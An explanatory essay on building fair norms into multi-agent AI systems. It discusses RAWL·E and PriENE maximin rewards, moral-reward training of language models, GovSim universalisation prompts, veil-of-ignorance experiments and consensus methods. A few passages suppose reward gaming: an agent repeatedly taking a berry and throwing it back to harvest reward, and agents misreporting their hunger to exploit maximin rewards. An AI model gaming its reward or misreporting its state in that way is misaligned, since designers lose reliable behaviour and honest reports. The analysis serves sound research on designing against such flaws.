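The experiment supports the narrow claim that reward learners produce fairer outcomes when they also get a reward based on maximin. It doesn't test whether copying perpetuates unethical norms, which was the worry behind RAWL·E. The baseline agents learned from rewards, including a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry, and did not copy anyone. The simulation also had no unethical norm to perpetuate and no way for one agent to take another's food.

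Even this claim needs another control, because RAWL·E agents might have done better by helping the worst-off or simply by throwing more berries. An experimenter could test this by giving baseline agents a reward of 0.9 for every throw, regardless of who received the berry. If they did as well as RAWL·E agents, a general incentive to be generous would explain the results without maximin. Woodgate and colleagues also did not compare maximin with other principles in this paper, though a later method called PriENE combines several.

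All the agents could see everyone's exact well-being, which is a strong assumption. If D had to report its own hunger, it could claim 5 days left when it had 25, and A would earn a reward for acting on the false report. Delivery robots and trading programs usually lack information about how their actions affect the worst-off person, who may not even be part of the system. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple and say they wanted to show how to put a principle into practice rather than to be realistic.

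### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would start with an exploitative norm. Suppose a village has ten tall and ten short agents, all of which practise tribute. The experimenter replaces them one at a time with newcomers. In one set of runs the newcomers copy what others do, in another they learn from ordinary rewards, and in a third they also apply maximin. The experimenter then repeats everything in a village that starts with sharing. If Woodgate and colleagues are right, the results should look roughly like this:

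| Newcomers | Village starts with sharing | Village starts with tribute |
|---|---|---|
| Copy others | Sharing continues | Tribute continues |
| Learn from ordinary rewards | Whatever pays each agent best | Whatever pays each agent best |
| Also apply maximin | Sharing continues | Sharing replaces tribute |

In a village that starts with sharing, copying would look as good as applying the principle, so only a comparison with a village that starts with tribute can show the difference. If reward learners also abandoned tribute, the village would not need the principle.

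RAWL·E might not pass this test without changes. Suppose A gets a reward of 0.8 for taking a berry from D, the same as for finding one. If A already has a berry it could give away, taking D's berry incurs the usual penalty and leaves A with 0.4, while throwing its own berry to D earns 0.9, so A shares. But if A has no berry to give, it may have no way to raise the minimum. Under the rule in the experiment, A would then receive no penalty for taking D's berry and would earn the full 0.8. Under the rule in the algorithm, A would receive −0.4 because the minimum falls, but it would still gain 0.4 overall. A would lose by taking the berry only if the penalty exceeded 0.8.

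A might learn to take D's berry and throw it back repeatedly. It would receive a reward of 0.8 for taking the berry and another 0.9 each time it threw the berry back, because each return would raise the minimum. If the game allowed theft, the designer would have to penalise harming the worst-off more heavily than failing to help them.

The experimenter should also vary the pressure from other agents. For a RAWL·E agent, throwing is worth 0.5 more than eating, so if the tall agents punished generosity by more than that, it would go back to eating. Reward shaping makes the principle one consideration among several, so a large enough sanction can outweigh it. Woodgate and colleagues raise the related concern that combining different objectives in one number allows implicit trade-offs between them.

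Finally, the village could mix agents that copy the majority with agents that apply the principle. In the earlier model of majority copying, tribute died out if slightly more than 11% of agents always refused to take part. An experiment could test whether a similar share of principle-based agents is enough to end tribute, and how much larger the share must be if those agents can only estimate who is worst off.

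### Training language models on moral rewards

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) used moral rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model, to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

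Tennant and colleagues used separate rewards for two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 4. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4 and defecting gives 2, so a utilitarian player should always cooperate. The deontological reward punishes a player for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. It favours neither move against someone who defected.

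The training also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. This is encouraging for correcting agents that have picked up bad habits, although this habit came from the game's rewards and not from copying others. The model's moral behaviour carried over to some, but not all, of the four other games that Tennant and colleagues tried.

A model can succeed in such tests without having learned the principle. If cooperating is always right in the training game, the model may have learned "pick the cooperative option" instead of "maximise the total". A game in which both players get more from the option that counted as defection in training would help distinguish the two, because only a model that had learned the utilitarian principle would switch to that option. *MoralReason (2025)* makes a similar criticism, that the training and test games of Tennant and colleagues are too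 alike to prove that the model generalises. It also objects that they trained only the model's decisions, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached them. *MoralReason* trains the model's reasoning too, so that it learns to deliberate as a particular ethical theory requires.

More recently, *Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) tested whether moral training carries over to quite different settings, using a language model trained with moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which a whole group decides how much to pay into a common fund. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. The difficulty of the game also had to suit the model's ability.

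If this result holds up, the Prisoner's Dilemma was a poor choice of training game. One possible reason is that a player in a two-person game can do well by treating its partner as its partner treated it. In a group, withholding a contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, so the player has to consider them too. The 35% reduction in one model's harmful actions is a maximum, so the typical reduction was probably smaller. It is also not evidence that fairer norms emerge in a group.

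### Asking "what if everybody did that?"

A designer can also put a principle into a language model's instructions without training the model. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double every month, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents try to prevent this for twelve months.

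Each agent can safely catch 10 tons from a full lake, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each catches 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and double to 80. Another catch of 12 tons each leaves 20, which double to 40. The agents want 60 tons in the third month, but only 40 remain, and the lake collapses.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in this scenario and two equivalent ones, about a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most groups destroyed their resource quickly, often in the first month. Even the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in only 53% of its runs. Llama-2-70B received a perfect score for equality in the fishery because each agent took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake.

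The researchers then gave the agents a form of the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which philosophers call universalisation. Groups survived four months longer on average, but the effect on average survival time over five runs varied a lot between models and scenarios.

| Months survived | Fishery, without prompt | Fishery, with prompt | Pasture, without prompt | Pasture, with prompt |
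|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |

With the prompt, Llama-3-70B went from immediate collapse to complete success in the fishery, but it did not improve in the pasture, although the mathematics is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that models find the fishery easier because they have to keep track only of fish, whereas in the pasture they have to think about both sheep and grass. If the models had been applying a general moral principle, changing the scenario should have mattered less.

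The prompt also told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and it gave the correct amount for that month, sparing them much of the calculation. This is a factual forecast, not an ethical principle, so the agents may have improved either because they took others into account or because they now knew the safe limit. When Piatti and colleagues asked individual models how much to harvest, without group discussion, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. This suggests that many of them couldn't work out the limit, whatever their values.

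*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the fishery experiment and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. It confirmed that large models could sustain the lake with or without the universalisation prompt, while smaller ones failed without it, though the replication was limited to three runs per model. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven and colleagues, 2025) tested more and less abstract versions of universalisation, along with Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing without knowing one's own position. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones did better when the limits were only implied. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

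Much of the original improvement therefore seems to come from the numbers. A designer who already knows the safe limit can tell the agents what it is, and does not need them to apply a principle. A principle would be most useful when nobody has worked out the limit, but these prompts have helped least in that case. The finding about newer models gives some reason to expect this to change.

Universalisation also doesn't guarantee fairness. With the prompt, GPT-3.5 groups in the pasture lasted almost five months longer, but their equality score fell from 91 to 81 out of 100. Tribute would pass the universalisation test, as it passes the generalisation test, so the prompt might protect the village's bushes but not C and D.

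Piatti and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment when they added a greedy newcomer to a group of four agents that had spent three months learning to cooperate. The newcomer's instructions were to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With GPT-4o, the share of groups that lasted all twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and the equality score from 94 to 72. In one run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then reduced its catch after the others talked to it. However, a single greedy agent among cooperators is a weaker challenge than an exploitative norm that everyone already follows, and these agents did not have the universalisation prompt.

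Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the same groups and found that a model good at sustaining the lake can lead a weaker one to behave similarly. The weaker model would presumably follow a bad example just as readily.

### When the principle costs something

In GovSim, restraint benefits the whole group and usually each agent, because overfishing can leave no fish for anyone. A principle such as maximin may instead require A to give up berries permanently. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge (2025)* tested language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games where moral behaviour conflicted with their own payoff. Even when the scenario made the moral issue explicit, the agents often failed to act morally, especially if doing so would reduce their payoff. Agents therefore need a reason to comply with a principle as well as a description of it, and RAWL·E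 provides that reason by changing the reward.

An agent must also apply its principle consistently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) measures whether agents built on leading language models follow a coherent moral policy when their circumstances vary in small, random ways. It cites earlier studies in which models gave different answers to the same moral dilemma when asked again or when the wording changed slightly. According to its subtitle, such agents "lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment".

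Small inconsistencies matter more in a group. If four agents each share when they should 90% of the time, and their lapses are independent, all four will do so only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For a village of ten, the figure is about 35%. The lapses may also be correlated, since the agents often run on the same model and a population can have biases that no single agent shows. If the same wording leads all of them to keep their berries on the same day, D gets nothing.

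## What should agents do when principles or people disagree?

An agent could apply its principle perfectly and still have the wrong principle. The utilitarian formula selected keeping as the norm for the berry village, while maximin selected giving and the egalitarian formula selected pooling. An agent that gives weight to all three principles needs a way to combine them, and its designer then has to deal with people who reject the result.

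### Three principles in one agent

PriENE, the method that Woodgate and Ajmeri designed for this purpose, starts with a learner that pursues its own reward. Before and after each action, the agent calculates the group's utilitarian, maximin and egalitarian scores. Each principle then yields a self-directed sanction f, which is positive if the score improved, negative if it got worse, and zero if it stayed the same. The agent averages the sanctions and adds the average to its ordinary reward r:

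r′ = r + (f_utilitarian + f_maximin + f_egalitarian) / 3

Suppose A, B, C and D have 12, 10, 8 and 2 berries. A discovers seven more, keeps six and gives one to D. The total rises from 32 to 39 and the minimum from 2 to 3, but the distance from equality grows from 12 to 17, so two sanctions are positive and one is negative. If A instead takes D's last two berries and gets three units of well-being from them, the total still rises, but the minimum falls and the distance from equality grows.

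Averaging is one way to combine the sanctions. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two others that may suit different situations: using the most common sanction, or giving a negative sanction whenever any principle gives one, which works like a veto. The table uses a value of 0.4 for each sanction, as in RAWL·E.

| Combining rule | A shares its discovery (+, +, −) | A takes D's berries (+, −, −) |
|---|---|---|
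| Average | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Most common | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Veto | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The average and majority rules reward A for sharing its discovery, but the veto rule punishes A for it, even though sharing leaves D better off and nobody worse off. All three rules punish the theft, but the average does so only weakly. If taking the berries is worth 0.3 more to A than leaving them, a penalty of 0.4 deters A but one of 0.13 does not. Choosing the combining rule is therefore also an ethical decision, and the designer can't use the three principles to make it, because they are what the rule has to combine.

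The result also depends on which principles are on the list. Maximin and egalitarianism often agree, since helping the worst-off agent usually reduces inequality, so together they tend to outvote the utilitarian principle. Adding a second version of utilitarianism would often produce a tie. A sanction records only the direction of a change, so an act that adds ten berries to the total and leaves D half a berry worse off gets the same three signs as one that adds half a berry and leaves D with nothing.

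Woodgate considers it reasonable to use each principle where it works best, which avoids averaging but requires someone to decide where each one works best. She also suggests both rewarding ethical behaviour and explicitly preventing unethical outcomes. For instance, a ban on theft could apply before the agent calculates any average.

### How PriENE performed

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested PriENE in another berry-picking world, where each agent can collect berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. They compared PriENE agents with purely self-interested agents and with agents that apply one principle, across 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. The best result in each row is in bold.

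| Average | Self-interested | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of berries | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | **0.37** |
| Fewest berries of any agent | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | **3.23** | 2.81 |
| Most berries of any agent | 35.48 | **42.90** | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | **79.51** | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Length of episode (steps) | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | **106.85** |

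PriENE societies had the lowest inequality and lasted longest. Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE also met each principle's aim better than agents following that principle alone, with less inequality than egalitarian agents, a higher minimum than maximin agents and a higher total than utilitarian ones. But egalitarian agents had the highest minimum, and maximin agents had the highest total. If the village's only goal was to help its worst-off member, egalitarian agents were the best choice.

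PriENE's lead was also tiny, at 0.01 on the Gini index and less than one step of survival. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and give only averages, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison with self-interested agents is more encouraging, since PriENE raised both the minimum, by 36%, and the total, by 14%.

Surprisingly, maximin hardly improved the minimum here, at 2.09 berries against 2.06 for self-interested agents, although it had raised the lowest well-being by about half in the RAWL·E allotments. This may be because a maximin sanction depends only on the poorest agent's position. A gift to the second-poorest agent earns nothing under maximin but usually improves the egalitarian score, so egalitarian agents may get more practice at giving.

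### When people reject the principle

PriENE settles conflicts only between principles its designer selected, and the people affected may accept none of them. Woodgate distinguishes disagreements about facts, preferences and what is right. Villagers might disagree about how far pooling would reduce the harvest, which a trial could settle. A and B might want the same tree. Villagers might also disagree about whether D's hunger matters more than A's right to what it picked, and a trial would not settle that.

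Woodgate objects that building one moral doctrine into AI may impose beliefs on people who reasonably reject them. Even a principle that was correct in every situation would face this objection. But if A objects to maximin and the designer removes it, C and D have to live with whatever norm remains, and they may object to that. The designer therefore can't avoid imposing a norm on people by leaving a principle out, and several researchers have looked for a fair way to choose.

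### Choosing without knowing your position

One proposal is to let people choose the principle from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, so that nobody can pick the one that favours their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five online studies with 2,508 people in the UK (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different densities. The other three were bots, although the researchers presented them as people in four of the studies.

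The group also had an AI assistant, and the participant chose the principle it followed. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the densest fields. Some participants chose before they knew their own field and others afterwards. They expected a bonus that depended on their harvest, so a generous choice could appear to cost them money.

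In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil of ignorance were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off than those who knew their field. In the second study, with 890 people, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high. For example, if 40% of those who knew their field had chosen it, that ratio would correspond to about 63% behind the veil.

The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, the figures were 29% and 33%. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so participants gave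 up nothing by being generous.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil made people think about fairness. In the first study, whether a participant mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. If political views matter so little, the veil could help political opponents agree. The 51% is less convincing, because participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally mention fairness.

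The veil's effect also depended on how the options were described. In the fifth study, the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects only in bar charts, and the veil made no significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a proper description to reason morally. A sceptic could reply that a phrase such as "most disadvantaged" steers people towards one answer, in which case whoever writes the descriptions has a lot of influence.

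The veil also doesn't determine which principle a rational person would choose. A villager with an equal chance of being A, B, C or D could expect an average of 8 berries under keeping, 7.25 under giving and 4.5 under pooling. It would choose keeping if it wanted the highest average, as the economist John Harsanyi's argument implies, or giving if it mainly feared ending up as D, as Rawls predicted. Weidinger and colleagues offered only these two kinds of principle, although earlier experiments had found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. They cite a 2019 paper by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, who used moral dilemmas instead of harvests and found that the veil made people more likely to favour the greater good.

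Another criticism is that the veil hides facts that matter. If D has few berries because A fenced off its bushes last year, D may have a claim against A in particular, but someone behind the veil sees only that one position has 2 berries and another has 12. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts that the veil alone leads people to ignore the real world too much, but defends it as a check on bias. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports that the researchers consider their study "only a part of the puzzle" and would like it repeated in other regions and cultures.

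### Calculating a consensus

Instead of asking people to forget who they are, a designer could collect the values they already hold and combine them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, do this by looking for the position that is closest to everyone's. If person i has influence wᵢ and holds view vᵢ, the consensus is the x that minimises

(Σ wᵢ |vᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

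The designer picks p. When p is 1, the formula minimises the total disagreement, which gives the median view. When p is 2, it gives the average. When p is infinite, it minimises the largest disagreement, which gives the midpoint between the two most extreme views. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first solution utilitarian and the last egalitarian.

Suppose five villagers say that fairness should have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the village's decisions. The consensus is 0.3 if p is 1, 0.42 if p is 2, and 0.55 if p is infinite. If p is infinite, the villager who said 0.9 could raise the consensus to 0.6 by saying 1.0 instead, and so has a reason to exaggerate. The same exaggeration would not change the consensus if p were 1.

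The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" can mislead, because the formula measures how far the consensus is from each agent's opinion, not how well off each agent is. An agent with plenty of berries and an unusual belief that it should keep them all would count as the worst off. The egalitarian version would then move the consensus towards that agent, even if D went hungry.

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with European Values Study data from 34 countries. They use the same two values as Serramia and colleagues, religiosity and permissiveness. One question is whether adoption by homosexual couples is acceptable, on a scale from −1 to 1. The overall score in the table weights the two judgements by the importance of each value.

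| | Weight on religiosity | Adoption judged by religiosity | Adoption judged by permissiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, countries count equally | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| p = 1, countries count by population | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.19 | +0.11 |
| p infinite, either way of counting | 0.58 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The European consensus rejects adoption if p is 1 and each country counts equally, but accepts it if each country counts by population. If p is infinite, influence drops out of the formula. The weight on religiosity is then halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study only as an illustration, but it shows how much the person who sets the parameters can decide.

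A consensus may also represent nobody's view. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. The consensus will also rank security first, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's. If they judge gun ownership at +1 and −1, the average is 0. Abia and colleagues would combine personal interpretations only where the differences are small, and they suggest that cultural differences may call for group discussion instead of calculation.

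*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows several agreements instead of requiring a single consensus. Each agent starts with its own values and a limit on how far it will compromise. In every round, it moves towards the values of the agents it is linked to, while still giving weight to its original values. Two agents stay linked only if their values are close enough to fall within both agents' limits. When the process settles, each linked group has its own agreement.

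They applied this to 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The loosest limits produced one group, intermediate ones three or eight, and the tightest 45, many with a single member. The eight-group result showed a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden. One group's favourite policy, supplying the whole of the Netherlands with sustainable energy, was another group's last choice.

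With more groups, people ended up closer to their original views, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a substantial improvement over the single consensus. But some improvement is almost guaranteed. If each of the 876 people formed their own group, they would all get exactly what they wanted without agreeing on anything, and the municipality would still have to decide whether to supply the whole country.

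Separate agreements work for choices that each group can carry out without the others. In the original village, A and B each pick four berries, while C and D each pick two. A and B might agree to keep what they pick, and C and D might agree to share, but C and D would gain nothing because neither has more than the other. They need A and B to share too, and the method puts A and B in a different group precisely because they don't want to.

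### Negotiating standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A system that divides food would have different standards from one that gives its owner legal advice. People could agree on what a fair divider of food should do without sharing a complete moral theory, just as people of different religions can agree on what a good referee does. The paper also warns that combining people's preferences gives them a reason to misreport what they want, and that the result may not match what is good for people or what is acceptable.

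Negotiation has a different weakness, because its result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose tall and short agents could gather 14 berries a day together but only 12 separately, and they split the two extra berries equally.

| Berries per day | A (tall) | B (tall) | C (short) | D (short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If talks fail, each keeps what it picks | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement reached from there | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
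| If talks fail, tribute continues | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement reached from there | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both agreements benefit all four agents, so each would have reason to sign either one. But the second carries tribute over into the agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* relies on contractualism, a family of theories about which principles people could agree to on fair terms. A contractualist can reply that C should not have to bargain under the threat of tribute. That is a good reply, but it depends on a judgment that tribute is unfair, made before the negotiation starts.

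In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) describe how people might govern a system of agents together. They count everyone with an interest in the system as a stakeholder, including people who make no decisions in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, for example, the patient has a stake in how the system works but, unlike the nurse and doctor, generally does not act within it.

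Murukannaiah and colleagues propose a negotiation in which each offer is a complete specification of the system, and stakeholders accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. Before agreeing, they see simulations of what a specification would lead to. For instance, a phone agent that always puts safety above privacy might ring loudly in a meeting because a relative is calling, and the user's colleagues might object. The stakeholders also choose an "ethical posture" for the whole system, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, though each user may have a different one.

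The paper is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence that such negotiations succeed. It also brings back learning from behaviour. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that surveys reveal people's values, because answers to hypothetical dilemmas have failed to predict what people do. They want agents to learn values by observing what their users do and whom others sanction, and by reasoning about why people acted as they did. If an agent watched C hand over its berries but didn't reason about why, it might conclude that C values peace more than food, and the negotiation would start from a false account of what C wants.

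In practice, participation is usually incomplete too. Abia and colleagues report that about 6.5% of Parisians took part in the city's participatory budget in 2023, and some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier than average. To correct for this, Abia and colleagues suggest using a value system that represents the whole population. This would combine negotiation or voting with a calculated consensus.

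### Can a fair procedure justify using preferences?

All four proposals reintroduce preferences. Weidinger and colleagues use the word "preferences" for what people choose behind the veil. A calculated consensus combines value systems, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also call "value-based preferences". A negotiator accepts or rejects an offer according to its preferences. In Murukannaiah and colleagues' proposal, agents learn what people prefer by watching them.

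Each proposal can avoid the is–ought fallacy by relying on a normative premise such as "agents ought to follow standards that the people affected have chosen by a fair procedure". This premise is better than "agents ought to follow the norms of their village" because it gives a reason to reject some norms that people follow. For example, Pennsylvania's convention denied Black men the vote without giving them an equal say, so it did not reach that decision by a fair procedure.

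A fair procedure can also justify enforcing a rule without showing that the rule is right. People who lose a vote often still think the law is wrong but accept that the government may enforce it. This is the most useful answer to Woodgate's objection. If A had an equal say and lost, it cannot complain that the designer imposed maximin on it, but it can still argue that maximin is mistaken and try to change the decision.

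But an equal say does not prevent exploitation. If a third tall agent joined the village, the tall agents could outvote C and D by three to two and choose tribute. The veil of ignorance would make this less likely, because no voter would know whether it was tall. A rule that no vote may take away the food an agent needs would limit the damage, but it would still allow a tribute of one berry, which would leave C and D with just enough to survive. A rule against forcing any agent to give up what it has picked would ban tribute altogether. Both rules rely on a moral judgement that does not come from the vote.

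So designing the procedure also requires principles. Someone has to decide who counts as affected, whether to count people or countries, and what to forbid even if a majority supports it. These choices are easier to justify to people who disagree than a complete moral theory, because an agent can accept equal votes without knowing whether it will win. Weidinger and colleagues similarly concede that their evidence can inform the debate about principles but cannot settle it.

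### Principled agents among selfish ones

Even if a village agreed on a principle, some of its agents might ignore it. Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier with random partners, and half of them always cooperate while the rest always defect. Cooperators get 3 or 0 points, an average of 1.5, and defectors get 4 or 1, an average of 2.5. Defectors average one point more than cooperators whatever the mix, so if owners replace their least successful agents with copies of the most successful, cooperation disappears.

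The result changes if agents respond to how others behave. Suppose some agents start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move. Two of them paired together earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A defector paired with one of them gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 13 in total. Among such agents, a selfish learner does better by cooperating. Of the two rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave their language model, the deontological one allows defecting against a partner that has just defected, while the utilitarian one favours cooperating even with a partner that always defects.

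Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi also studied mixed populations in 2024, using reinforcement learners that followed different moral theories or none. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could choose their partners. Some types of moral agent, but not all, steered selfish agents towards cooperation. Partner choice protects agents by letting them avoid a known defector, which then loses its source of easy points.

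A principled agent can end up supporting an exploiter. Suppose A applies maximin, B is selfish, and each day B takes a berry from C. A sees that C is now the worst off and gives it a berry. C is back where it started, while A has lost a berry and B has gained one. A's reward rises each time it helps, and B gains a berry each time it takes one, so neither has a reason to stop. A could break the pattern by penalising B instead of only compensating C, but it would have to know who took the berry, and the maximin score does not include that information.

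Agents with different principles can get in each other's way too. A utilitarian agent might take two berries from D because another agent would benefit more from them, and a maximin agent might then give them back. If throwing a berry takes effort, the village uses up some of its effort every time the berries change hands. Woodgate and Ajmeri compared only societies in which all agents had the same principle or combination of principles, and they list mixed societies as future work.
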